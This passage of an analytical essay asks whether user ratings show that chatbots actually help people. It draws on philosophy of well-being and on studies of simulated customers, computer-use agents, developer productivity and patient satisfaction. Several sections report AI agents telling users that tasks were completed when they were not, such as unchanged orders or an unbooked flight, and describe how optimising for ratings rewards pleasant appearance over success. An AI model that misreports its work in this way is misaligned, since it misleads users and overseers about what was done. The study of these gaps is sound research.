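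| A programmer rates code after running it | Mostly, apart from hidden faults | Usually | Usually |
| The tax user rates the reply | No | Perhaps, if she checked the form | Yes |
| A patient rates an explanation of her lab results | Only if the explanation is right | Often not | Yes |
| A hired rater compares two answers | Sometimes | Depends on training and time | No |

Hired raters fail the last condition because they apply somebody else's standard. OpenAI, for instance, intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) partly as guidelines for the people who label its training data. Hired raters' verdicts may still be good evidence of whether an answer is correct, but Hausman's argument about people pursuing their own good doesn't apply to them.

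Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the account's defenders still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best available. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as the claim that illness makes people worse off, to tell when people are good judges of their own interests. Hersch objects that platitudes can equally support using life satisfaction surveys or objective indicators such as life expectancy as evidence, and that the account therefore gives no guidance when the measures conflict.

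This objection seems easier to answer for some chatbot replies than for others. If a user likes a chatbot's help with a tax form but an accountant finds a duplicate deduction, the accountant is plainly the better judge of whether the form is right. It is much less clear whose verdict should count, or for what, when a user likes a poem and a critic doesn't.

Hausman himself raises a problem that better information wouldn't solve. People often form preferences at the moment of choosing, so someone steered towards one option may be just as content as if she had been steered towards another. A chatbot that recommends a laptop could get a thumbs-up for either of two models, even if one would suit the buyer much better. Her approval would be some evidence that the laptop is acceptable, but not that it was the better choice. Hausman concludes that people's approval is evidence of their welfare but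 not proof of it.

### Wants whose object is an experience

Ratings are most reliable when a person wants an experience. Someone who asks for a joke because she wants to be amused can tell whether she is amused, and nothing discovered later about the joke could show that she wasn't. She can hardly be wrong about whether she got what she wanted, so her rating is nearly exact evidence of whether her desire was fulfilled. The same is true when someone wants to be comforted after a bad day or to get lost in a story.

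The evidence is not quite exact, because people can be polite or rate an experience before it is over. A bedtime story that delights a child for five minutes and then gives her nightmares may have received a thumbs-up before the nightmares began. These are ordinary measurement problems, and a company could reduce them by asking later or more carefully. An outside expert would have little to add, since the user knows best whether she laughed.

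When people want something about the world, such as a safe dose of medicine or a bridge that will hold, they can make the same kind of mistake as the tax user.

Many requests are for both a feeling and an outcome. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is preparing for a tough conversation with her boss, and ChatGPT might help her walk in feeling "grounded and confident". She can report accurately on her confidence, but she probably also wants the conversation to go well, and she can't yet know whether it will. In another, a user needs to understand her lab results. Understanding is more than an experience, because a person can feel that she understands a number and have its meaning backwards.

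A request doesn't always reveal which kind of want someone has. Someone whose dog has died might ask a chatbot whether the dog suffered because she wants comfort, or the truth, or to be comforted by the truth. If the chatbot gently tells her that the dog felt nothing and she gives the answer a thumbs-up, her rating is excellent evidence that the answer comforted her but almost no evidence about what the dog felt.

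## The case that believing a want was met is itself the benefit

Some philosophers would say that a want benefits a person when she believes it has come true, whether or not it has. On this view, if the woman who asked about her dog believes that it didn't suffer, her wish that it hadn't has done her all the good it can. A sincere thumbs-up would then record the benefit itself, even if the dog did suffer.

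### Wants that come true unheard

The case for this view usually starts with an example in which someone wishes a sick stranger well, and the stranger recovers without the well-wisher ever hearing of it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, uses this example to reject the theory that every fulfilled desire makes a person's life go better. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, quotes a similar example from Shelly Kagan, who imagines hoping that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the theory implies that his life has gone better, which Kagan calls absurd.

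In both examples something the person wants comes true and nothing in his life changes. Forrester suggests varying them so that the person finds out. If the well-wisher learns that the stranger has recovered, or the other man learns that the number is prime, each now seems better off, although the stranger and the atoms haven't changed. Apparently they didn't benefit before because they were unaware. Forrester adds the case of an author under a repressive regime whose friend smuggles his manuscript abroad. Readers there admire it, but he never finds out, and Forrester thinks he doesn't benefit either.

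Parfit instead thought the trouble with the stranger's recovery was that it wasn't part of the well-wisher's own life, so he considered what he called the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. His example is an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. On this theory, it isn't bad for the exile if an avalanche kills one of them. But if their lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed at something he badly wanted to do, and his life is worse even though he never finds out. Similarly, someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if people deceive him successfully. The woman with the duplicate deduction wants to have paid what she owes, which is a desire about her own conduct, so on the Success Theory the error presumably makes her worse off.

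James Griffin, another philosopher of well-being, discussed an "experience requirement", on which nothing can affect a person's well-being without affecting her experience. In a passage that Heathwood quotes, Griffin complains that people's desires spread too widely over the world for all of them to bear on well-being. But he also thinks that if somebody cheated him out of an inheritance he never expected, he might be worse off without knowing it. The money would have bought him experiences he now won't have, though, so even an experientialist can say he lost something. Parfit's exile is a harder case for experientialists, because his experiences are the same whether or not his children's lives go wrong.

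Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* objects that Parfit's restriction excludes too much. Many people care about their sports team as strongly as they care about much of their own lives, and a win seems good for them even though the team achieved it. An awareness requirement handles this case better because it counts the win as good only for fans who know about it.

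### Heathwood's theory

Heathwood defends subjective desire satisfaction, the view that a person benefits from believing she has what she wants, even if she doesn't have it. A more modest view would count only fulfilled desires that she is aware of. On Heathwood's view, each time she believes she has something she currently wants for its own sake, that is good for her in proportion to the strength of the desire. Believing she lacks such a thing is bad for her in the same proportion, and the value of her life is the sum of these benefits and harms.

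On this theory, the well-wisher does not benefit from the stranger's recovery, because he has no belief that it happened. A false report of the recovery would benefit him as much as a true one, provided he believed it.

Heathwood's more surprising claim is that this theory and the best version of hedonism are the same theory. He first rejects the idea that pleasure is a particular sensation, since people who want peace and quiet, and get it, can be perfectly content without any such sensation. Pleasure is an attitude instead: being pleased that something is so. This doesn't require the thing to be true. Al Gore, Heathwood says, was for a time delighted at winning an election that he had not won. It does require belief, and Heathwood argues that the only other ingredient is desire:

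being pleased that *p* = wanting *p* for its own sake + believing *p*

If so, a hedonist who says that being pleased is what makes life good is making the same claim as a desire theorist who says that believing one's desires are fulfilled is what makes life good.

An obvious difficulty for the equation is that people sometimes get what they want and don't enjoy it. Heathwood once wanted a bowl of Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, and found it disgustingly sweet. He replies that he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so he never wanted it and believed he was getting it at the same time. That is plausible in this case, but the reply is less convincing if the only sign that someone has stopped wanting a thing is that she doesn't enjoy it, because then no example could count against the equation.

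Even if Heathwood is right, a thumbs-up records the benefit imperfectly. Few people want a correct tax form for its own sake, so believing the form is correct helps the tax user only if it leads her to believe something she cares about more, such as that she has dealt honestly with the tax office.

### Davis's formula

Feldman (2007), in *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, examines an earlier and more precise version of the idea, which the philosopher Wayne Davis published in 1981:

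happiness at a moment = Σ *b*(P) × *d*(P)

The sum includes every thought P the person is having at that moment. Her degree of belief in P, *b*, ranges from −1 (certain that P is false) to +1 (certain that it is true). The strength of her desire for P, *d*, is negative for things she wants to avoid and has no upper limit.

Davis's account defines happiness, not well-being. To make it a theory of benefit, one must add that a happier life is better for the person living it. But the account is close to the sum in Heathwood's theory, and Heathwood describes his own account of happiness in *Happiness and desire satisfaction* as similar in its fundamentals to Davis's.

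Feldman imagines a man called Bob who wants to be healthy, wealthy and wise, each with a strength of 10, and is certain that he is all three. Suppose Bob is healthy, but his business partner has emptied his accounts and he isn't as wise as he thinks. The table compares Davis's sum with two others. One keeps Davis's products but counts only true thoughts. The other ignores belief. It adds the strength of each fulfilled desire and subtracts that of each unfulfilled one, which is how Parfit describes theories that add up a person's desires.

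| What Bob wants | Is it so? | Davis: belief × desire | Only true thoughts count | Only fulfilment counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Yes | 1 × 10 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| To be wealthy | No | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0 | −10 |
| To be wise | No | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **10** | **−10** |

When Bob opens his bank statement and becomes certain that he isn't wealthy, his happiness on Davis's formula falls from 30 to 10. The figure in the last column doesn't change, because it already fell when he lost the money. If Bob instead asks a chatbot to read the statement and it wrongly tells him that his finances are fine, his happiness stays 20 points higher on Davis's formula, but he gains nothing in the last column.

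Feldman thinks the formula fails even as an account of happiness, partly because it double counts. Bob and Phyllis both want to get going on a trip. As the car starts, Phyllis thinks only about being on her way, while Bob also thinks about the starter relay, the starter motor, the choke and the ignition, and wants each of them to work. Under the formula, he can be five times as happy as she is, though both are grinning equally. Feldman's repair, which Davis hinted at, is to count only what people want for its own sake. Counting approvals would need the same repair, since an assistant that reports five completed steps hasn't done five times as much good as one that reports the finished job.

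The other problem is harder to solve. Feldman imagines a depressed graduate student, Glum, who strongly wants to publish papers and find a good job but is sure he won't. A therapist convinces him that he will, but he remains depressed. Davis's formula implies that he should be happier, because he now believes he will get what he wants. Heathwood could reply, as with the cereal, that Glum's desires must have faded, but Feldman describes him as wanting these things badly. Feldman concludes that happiness requires taking pleasure in what one believes one is getting, which is more than wanting it and believing one is getting it. If he is right, a depressed user could sincerely report that a chatbot gave her what she wanted and be no happier.

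### Deceived lives

Robert Nozick's experience machine is an objection to any theory that says belief is enough. He thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, because they want to be a certain kind of person, and because the machine would confine them to a reality made by other people. Heathwood's theory implies that a person in the machine who believes all her desires have come true is doing extremely well.

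The machine is strange, and people may distrust it for reasons unrelated to well-being. Kagan's example of a deceived businessman involves no such technology. The man dies content, believing that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his company is thriving. But his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner was embezzling. Most people would not wish this life on a friend, even if the friend would never find out.

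Heathwood replies that such lives do go well for the people living them. They seem bad, he says, because people also judge lives by their dignity, virtue and achievement, and the deceived life does poorly by those standards. This explanation works well enough for someone who has chosen to spend her life in a tank. It fits the businessman less well, because he did nothing undignified. Other people wronged him, and one feels sorry for him on hearing the story. Heathwood could say that the pity comes from imagining how the businessman would have felt if he had found out, and that is hard to rule out by asking people for their reactions.

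Thomas Nagel made a related point, that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that their unhappiness isn't all that makes it bad. This is a good argument against a hedonist who thinks people value loyalty only for the feelings it gives them. It has less force against Heathwood, whose businessman wants loyalty for its own sake and would suffer on learning that he had never had it. Heathwood still has to say that the betrayal didn't make the man worse off as long as he believed his wife was loyal.

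For readers who can't accept that a deluded life is as good as the real life it resembles, Heathwood describes a revised theory. In it, a subjectively satisfied desire is worth more when the belief that it was met is true, so the deluded life is worse. He can revise hedonism in the same way, which preserves his main claim that hedonism and the desire theory coincide. But a company could not use the revised theory to show that a mistaken thumbs-up is as good as an accurate one.

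Lin disputes the arguments for experientialism. One is that it explains why nothing that happens after a person's death can affect how well her life went. Lin answers that a simpler principle would also explain this, namely that nothing outside a person's lifetime can directly benefit or harm her. That principle still allows for harms during her life that she never notices. Another argument, which Lin finds more promising, is that experientialism explains why only beings with experiences can be well or badly off, and a rock can't. But other theories can explain this too, for example by requiring some conscious attitude for every benefit, without adding that experience is all that matters.

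### Satisfaction with a whole life

The philosopher L. W. Sumner wanted to respect people's own judgments of their lives without ignoring the facts, so he held that a person's life goes well when she is satisfied with it, provided that her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, cites Sumner's example of someone living "in ignorant bliss with a faithless partner". On his view, her life isn't going well now if she would be very dissatisfied on learning the truth. The autonomy condition requires that she formed her view of her life in the normal way, without anyone manipulating her.

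A thumbs-up for a single answer meets Sumner's information condition if the user would still give it after learning the facts. This is more lenient than requiring every belief to be true. A user who wouldn't mind an error of two pounds is as well off as she thinks she is, but one who would be appalled by the duplicate deduction isn't, even if she never hears of it. A user flattered into approval by the chatbot might fail the autonomy condition even if everything it told her was correct.

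Plant argues that theories like Sumner's are really desire theories. He relies on Parfit's distinction between local desires and global ones, which are about one's life, or part of it, as a whole. Parfit imagines someone giving you a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which you fulfil at once, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If every desire counts, the addiction has improved your life by fulfilling thousands of strong desires, but if only global desires count, it hasn't, because you would rather not be an addict. Plant asks how anyone could judge their life as a whole except by comparing it with how they want it to go as a whole. If no one can, being satisfied with one's life is the same thing as having one's global desires fulfilled.

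Plant argues that desire theories and life-satisfaction theories can each be based on a state of mind alone or depend partly on the world. This answers the objection that satisfaction is a state of mind, whereas fulfilment depends on the world. Heathwood's desire theory requires only that a person believe the desire is met, while Sumner's life-satisfaction theory requires more than a state of mind. So judging a whole life instead of a single want doesn't settle whether it matters that the person's beliefs are true.

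Plant then argues that the combined theory is false. If each person is the authority on how well her life is going, she can make it go as well as possible just by deciding that it is. Her reason could be that Paris is the capital of France. This would meet Sumner's information condition, because she is right about Paris. Plant reports that he has decided to judge his own life this way, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. He also objects that a dog can't assess its life as a whole, so the theory implies that setting a dog on fire doesn't reduce its well-being. He finds this implication unacceptable.

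The first objection would also defeat the idea that *approving* of an answer is the benefit, since a user could then improve her life by resolving to press the thumbs-up every time. Heathwood's theory avoids both objections, because dogs presumably have desires and beliefs, and people can't usually make themselves believe something just by deciding to, though someone else can often get them to believe it.

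### Necessary and sufficient

Parfit's stranger supports, at most, the claim that a person doesn't benefit from her want coming true unless she believes it has. Defending ratings as a record of benefit requires a different claim, that she benefits if she believes her want has come true. The first doesn't imply the second, just as needing a ticket to win a lottery doesn't mean that every ticket wins. If benefit requires awareness, it also requires that the want has come true, because nobody can be aware of something that isn't so. A thumbs-up requires only belief, so treating it as a record of benefit means treating belief as sufficient.

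Forrester accepts the first claim and rejects the second. On Forrester's theory, a person benefits from a fulfilled desire only while she is aware that she has the desire and that it is fulfilled. Forrester compares two imaginary people. The first has had all his desires come true but, because of misleading evidence, believes that none have. The second has had none of her desires come true but believes that all have. The plain desire-fulfilment theory implies that the first person is perfectly well off, while Heathwood's theory implies that the second is. Forrester thinks that neither is well off, which seems the most natural view.

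Forrester's main objection to treating belief as sufficient is that it recommends self-deception. If only belief mattered, someone who wanted a better life should find the easiest way to believe she had one, and working for a better life would be irrational whenever fooling herself took less effort. This argument is open to question when applied to individuals. People who want a correct tax form are usually trying to get a correct tax form, not to maximise their own well-being, so it isn't irrational for them to check the figures. The argument works better against a company, which does aim at its users' benefit, or says it does. If belief were sufficient, the company would have no reason on its users' behalf to correct a form when it could more cheaply convince them the form was correct, as long as the error never came to light.

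Forrester also argues that a belief that is true by luck isn't enough. The belief has to be connected to the fact in the way that makes it knowledge. Suppose a chatbot tells every user that her form is correct, and four out of five forms happen to be. Most users then believe something true, but the chatbot would have told them the same thing if their forms had been wrong. On Forrester's theory, none of them benefits from having a correct form until she has some better reason to think it is correct.

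The table shows how three theories apply to the tax form if the user wants a correct form for its own sake. Forrester gives only necessary conditions for benefit, so under that theory we can conclude at most that the user may benefit.

| The user's situation | Plain desire fulfilment | Forrester | Subjective desire satisfaction | Thumbs-up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The form is correct and she knows it | Benefits | May benefit | Benefits | Yes |
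| The form is correct, but the chatbot approves every form | Benefits | No benefit | Benefits | Yes |
| The form is correct, but she thinks it is wrong | Benefits | No benefit | No benefit | No |
| The form is wrong, but she thinks it is correct | No benefit | No benefit | Benefits | Yes |

Only the column for subjective desire satisfaction matches the thumbs-ups. Parfit's stranger is therefore the wrong example for a developer to use against the charge that optimizing ratings adopts an experience-only theory of well-being. One can agree that the stranger's recovery does the well-wisher no good if he never hears of it, and still consider the bottom row a failure. Counting that row as a success requires dropping the truth condition, and the stranger's case gives no reason to do that.

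Awareness may not even be necessary for a person to benefit from getting what they want. Yu, a desire theorist whom Forrester discusses, suggests that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have got it. The well-wisher would then gain a little from the stranger's recovery but lose something by not hearing of it, and the small net gain could easily be mistaken for none. Forrester replies with the example of a dog that wants its owner home while she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know where she is, yet it doesn't seem better off until it finds her. If Yu is right, the stranger's case doesn't show that awareness is necessary, a claim that ratings couldn't rely on anyway.

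A company that accepted Heathwood's theory would still have some reason to care about the facts. Heathwood discusses a thirsty person who drinks from a polluted river. Quenching his thirst is good in itself because it satisfies a desire, but drinking is bad for him overall because the illness that follows frustrates many others. Likewise, a false assurance that her tax form is correct benefits a user at first but is bad for her overall if a penalty notice follows. The theory therefore gives the company a reason to get the form right for her sake if she is likely to find out about an error, but not if she never will.

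## How often satisfied people did not get what they wanted

These theories of well-being give different advice mainly about people who are satisfied but wrong about having got what they wanted. If such people were rare, a company could accept any of the theories and build much the same chatbot. Few studies can show how common they are, because researchers have to record separately whether people approved and whether they got what they wanted.

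Those that do usually report one of two figures. The satisfied-but-failed rate is a share of the satisfied users, while the detection rate is a share of the failures. Suppose a chatbot gets a share *f* of tax forms wrong, users notice a share *d* of the errors, and everyone who doesn't notice an error gives a thumbs-up. Then:

satisfied-but-failed rate = *f*(1 − *d*) / (*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*))

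If users notice half the errors and are satisfied unless they notice one, a chatbot that gets 5% of forms wrong has a failure rate of 2.6% among satisfied users. For a chatbot that gets 40% wrong, the rate is 25%, although its users are just as observant. The failure rate among satisfied users is therefore hard to interpret without the overall failure rate. If the two are equal, satisfaction is no evidence of success.

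### Customer service

Companies often choose between versions of a customer-service agent by having one AI model play the customers and another score the conversations. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), who work at Amazon, compared such scores with what the agents had done. They used a public benchmark in which agents handle invented requests to a shop or an airline, such as changing an order. Success depends mainly on whether the shop's or airline's database ended up in the right state, which a program checks.

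Three people independently read 150 of these conversations and rated them from 1 to 7, without knowing which agents had succeeded. The panel rated 40 conversations 5 or higher, which the researchers counted as satisfied. The agent had failed in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), about the same rate as in all 150 conversations, where it failed in 86 (57.3%). The panel was satisfied with 27% of the failures and 27% of the successes.

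In one of the failures, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the panel rated the conversation 5.5. One pending order had never changed, so this case closely resembles the tax form one.

With only 40 satisfied conversations, the usual margin of error around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 71%, so satisfied conversations could fail noticeably less often than average, or more often. The correlation between rating and success is better evidence because it uses all 150 conversations. It was −0.15, with a margin from roughly −0.3 to 0, so the panel's ratings are unlikely to have been a useful sign of success in this sample.

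The researchers also chose the sample to include many failures, and they deliberately made some of the agents worse. The sample therefore wasn't typical of any real shop, and 57.5% is not an estimate of how many satisfied customers of a working service don't get what they wanted.

Another difficulty is that the study had no real customers, only an AI model playing them, and the annotators were onlookers. A real customer might remember that she had a third order pending, or check her account before rating. The annotators were more like hired raters who compare answers to other people's questions.

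The instructions matter even more, because the researchers told the annotators to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great to deal with without solving the problem. The annotators therefore had good reason to ignore success. They also rated how helpful each agent seemed, which is closer to believed fulfilment, and 63% of the conversations with high helpfulness scores had failed. But their scores for satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return rose and fell together, and Bodhwani and colleagues think all five mostly measured whether the interaction felt good. The study is therefore good evidence that a pleasant conversation and a completed task are different things, but weaker evidence about how often customers believe something false.

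### Judges who saw more

The researchers also instructed AI models to score the conversations in two roles. As an ordinary shopper, the model was given only what the customer would see. As a supervisor, it was also given the task and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands an agent sends to look up or change a record. The table gives the results for the 150 conversations the panel rated. The last column was calculated by subtraction, assuming every judge scored all 150.

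| Who rated | Rated satisfactory | Of these, failed | Failed among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 40 | 23 (57.5%) | 63 of 110 (57.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as shopper | 84 | 50 (59.5%) | 36 of 66 (54.5%) |
| GPT-5.5 as shopper | 126 | 75 (59.5%) | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as supervisor | 63 | 30 (47.6%) | 56 of 87 (64.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 as supervisor | 57 | 29 (50.9%) | 57 of 93 (61.3%) |

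The supervisors did better, since the conversations they approved failed less often than the ones they didn't approve, but about half of the approved conversations had still failed. They did much better on a larger set of about 3,700 conversations from 25 agents, which ranged from very weak to very strong. In that set, 20% of the conversations that Claude Opus 4.8 approved as supervisor had failed, compared with 40% of all the conversations. Success was presumably easier to tell from failure when the agents differed so much.

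The tool calls may not explain all of this, because the supervisors also had different instructions from the shoppers. The supervisors were told to put following company policy and resolving the task ahead of professionalism, while the shoppers were asked how the conversation felt. Bodhwani and colleagues say that what a judge can see matters more than how capable it is, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing the tool calls from the effect of the different instructions.

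The larger samples also cast some doubt on the claim that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success. Of the conversations that satisfied the AI shopper in the larger set, 33% had failed, compared with 40% overall. The figures were 53% and 68% in another test with the shop's tasks, and 70% and 79% when the researchers used a different AI model to play the customers. These ratings came from an AI model rather than people, and the differences are modest, but they suggest that satisfaction is sometimes weak evidence of success.

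Satisfaction also depended on the customer. The researchers gave each simulated customer one of six personalities, and the AI shopper's average score ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 across the six. Anxious customers and sceptical ones who haggled differed by 1.2 points in their scores, although agents succeeded in 38% of conversations with each group. A company that compared two agents by satisfaction could therefore reward the one whose customers were easier to please.

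Bodhwani and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in maths tutoring conversations that people had rated from 1 to 10. Of the 31 conversations rated 8 or more, 12 were wrong. One problem involved 11 players who each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then congratulated the student on a total of 165, when the right total is 330. The conversation was rated 10, although it contained the figures needed to spot the error. Without the failure rate for lower-rated conversations, these results don't show whether high ratings were informative.

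### Agents that operate a computer

The annotators in *GAUGE* never said whether they thought a task was done. *PersonaCUABench* asked its simulated users this directly. Each user requested, in her own words, a task from an existing benchmark, such as ordering food or sending an email on a copy of a real website. After each attempt, she saw the agent's final message and the pages it had left open, and said whether it had done what she asked.

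Agents failed in 800 of these attempts to act on a website. The simulated users judged 56% of the failed tasks complete, so they detected at most 44% of the failures. After they saw what had changed on the site, the share they judged complete fell to 27%.

However, in some of the recorded failures, the agent had done what the user asked. One user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent any offer. The agent prepared the offer, stopped before sending it and told her so. The benchmark's program recorded a failure because it found no sent offer, but she would have been right to believe that the agent had followed her instructions.

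The researchers looked more closely at 343 failures on tasks the same agent had completed when given the benchmark's original wording. The agent had correctly stopped at the user's request in 138 of these failures.

| What happened | Attempts | Judged done on delivery | Judged done after seeing the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped where the user asked | 138 | 62% | 7% |
| It failed, and its final message was inaccurate | 75 | 55% | 33% |
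| It failed, and its final message was accurate | 130 | 41% | 24% |

The fall from 62% to 7% is mostly an artefact of the instructions given to the model that played the user. These were still the benchmark's originals, under which a satisfied user would want the offer sent. When shown that nothing had changed on the site, the model therefore judged the task undone, even though its own messages had requested the pause. This exaggerates the overall drop, which was from 56% to 27%. Among the 205 ordinary failures, the share judged done fell from 46% to 27%, a smaller but still substantial drop.

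The bottom two rows suggest that inaccurate reports explain part of the mismatch. In one case, an agent chose a flight for the wrong year, couldn't get past the passenger form, and told the user it had arranged the checkout. But even when the final message was accurate, users judged 41% of the failures done. Some may have overlooked a missing detail, and others may have been content with less than the program required. The final message was inaccurate in 6% of these failures for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so how often users are misled depends partly on which product they use.

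Some fully completed tasks also got low ratings. Agents fully completed the task in 646 attempts where a simulated user had put the request in her own words. Of these, only 62.7% got the top rating of 5, and 25.9% got 3 or less. When the request used the benchmark's original wording, 84.1% of the completed tasks got a 5 and 9.5% got 3 or less.

Users often added conditions of their own, and an agent could pass the benchmark's test while ignoring them, so these low ratings don't show that users failed to recognise success. The test could also be too easy. A young user wanted help finding a cheap place for a group to stay, and the original task included sending the listing to a group chat. The agent passed without sending it because the program checked only the search settings. Even a program that inspects the result only checks it against somebody's specification, which may not be quite what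 the user wanted.

These results depend on how well an AI model imitates people. When rating delivery, the study's two human annotators came within one point of the simulated user's score about 80% of the time but matched it exactly only 37% of the time. The scores may have differed because the annotators knew less about what the user wanted, as with the TWIZ-v2 recipes, or because the model doesn't react as a person would. The researchers say simulated ratings can't replace feedback from real users.

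### Software developers and speed

Real people made a similar mistake about their own work in a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. Before each task, the developer predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the work took.

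| | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The measured effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% more time to 39% more. Even a 2% increase is far from what the developers believed, and their estimate had barely changed after many hours of using the tools.

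The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But to judge whether AI had saved time, a developer needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and each task was done only once. The researchers could estimate this only by comparing many tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

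An estimate of time saved isn't a satisfaction rating, and developers want things other than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using the AI code editor. A developer who wanted easier work may well have got it, and a thumbs-up from her would have been accurate, since the mistake was only about speed. The result also came from large, mature projects, where the developers had knowledge that the AI tools lacked, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other kinds of programming.

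METR's first study also does not describe the tools of 2026. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers didn't want to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

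The belief that AI saves time has probably become more accurate since early 2025, but that doesn't mean developers have become better at judging it. They already believed it when it was false, so better tools could have made the belief correct without anyone checking it.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more reliable lesson from the first trial than the slowdown itself. It applied that lesson to its own survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median answers were that AI made respondents three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. The survey didn't measure what they produced, so it can't show how far off these answers were. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that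 both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### Students and patients

The same thing can happen without AI. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly assigned students to a polished lecture or to a class on the same material where they worked through problems in groups. The students switched formats for a second topic. After each class, they rated how much they had learned and took a test.

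Students scored higher on the test after the active class but felt that they had learned more from the lecture. The researchers think this happened because a fluent lecture makes the material seem easy, while struggling with a problem feels like failing to understand it. A department that chose between the two methods by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the lecture, the less effective method.

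This is a stronger result than a lack of correlation, because higher ratings went with lower test scores. Students were randomly assigned, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But the study covered single classes at one selective university and tested students straight afterwards, so it provides little evidence about what they remember a year later. It is still relevant to people who ask a chatbot to explain something, such as their lab results.

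The evidence from medicine is more alarming and harder to interpret. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used national survey data on nearly 52,000 American adults, who had answered questions about their doctors and care. The most satisfied quarter of patients spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. Their risk of dying during follow-up was 26% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

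The association could be due to confounding, meaning that something else caused both the satisfaction and the deaths. Seriously ill people are more likely to die, and they also see their doctors more often, get to know them better and may be more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for patients' health and chronic conditions, and the association became stronger when they left out the sickest patients. This makes confounding by illness less likely, but a survey can't record everything a doctor knows about how ill someone is, and patients with the same recorded diagnosis can have very different prospects.

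The study was observational, so it can't show that pleasing patients harmed them. Doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do them no good, which would be a medical version of sycophancy, but the study didn't test whether this explained the result. A dying patient may also be right to be satisfied, since she could have wanted a doctor who listened and explained things honestly, and got one. The safest conclusion is that patients' satisfaction with their care is poor evidence of how long they will live, which most of the survey questions weren't about.

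### What the raters could see

One can't average these results into a single rate for chatbots, because the studies define success differently and researchers mostly chose tasks in which approval and outcome could plausibly differ. None of the studies included requests for jokes or bedtime stories, which users can judge reliably, so the rate across all chatbot requests is presumably lower than in *GAUGE*.

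The studies are more useful for showing where the gap is wide. The students couldn't see their test scores when they rated the class, and the developers couldn't see how long their tasks would have taken without AI. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence because the tasks and raters stay the same. In *PersonaCUABench*, ratings on delivery were higher for a completed task than for a failed one about 62% of the time, only slightly better than chance. After the simulated users saw the site, the figure was 76%, even with the requested stops counted against it.

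The crippled agents in *GAUGE* allow another comparison. They all use the same AI model with the same instructions, but each is limited in a different way. Some limits cut the model's messages short after a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and another ended the conversation after a few steps.

| Limit on the agent | Tasks completed | Panel's average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None (three versions) | 63% to 68% | 3.2 to 4.2 |
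| Messages cut off at 96 tokens | 20% | 2.9 |
| Messages cut off at 72 tokens, conversation at 12 steps | 2% | 3.1 |
| Messages cut off at 48 tokens, conversation at the first error | 0% | 2.7 |
| Conversation cut off at 6 steps | 0% | 4.6 |

The panel rated an average of at most about a dozen conversations per version, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern makes sense. Anyone can see when a message breaks off in the middle, and all three agents with shortened messages got low ratings. The agent whose only restriction was a six-step limit wrote complete, helpful messages but ran out of steps before it could change anything. The panel rated it above all three unrestricted versions, even though it completed none of its tasks.

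## How training on ratings rewards the appearance of success

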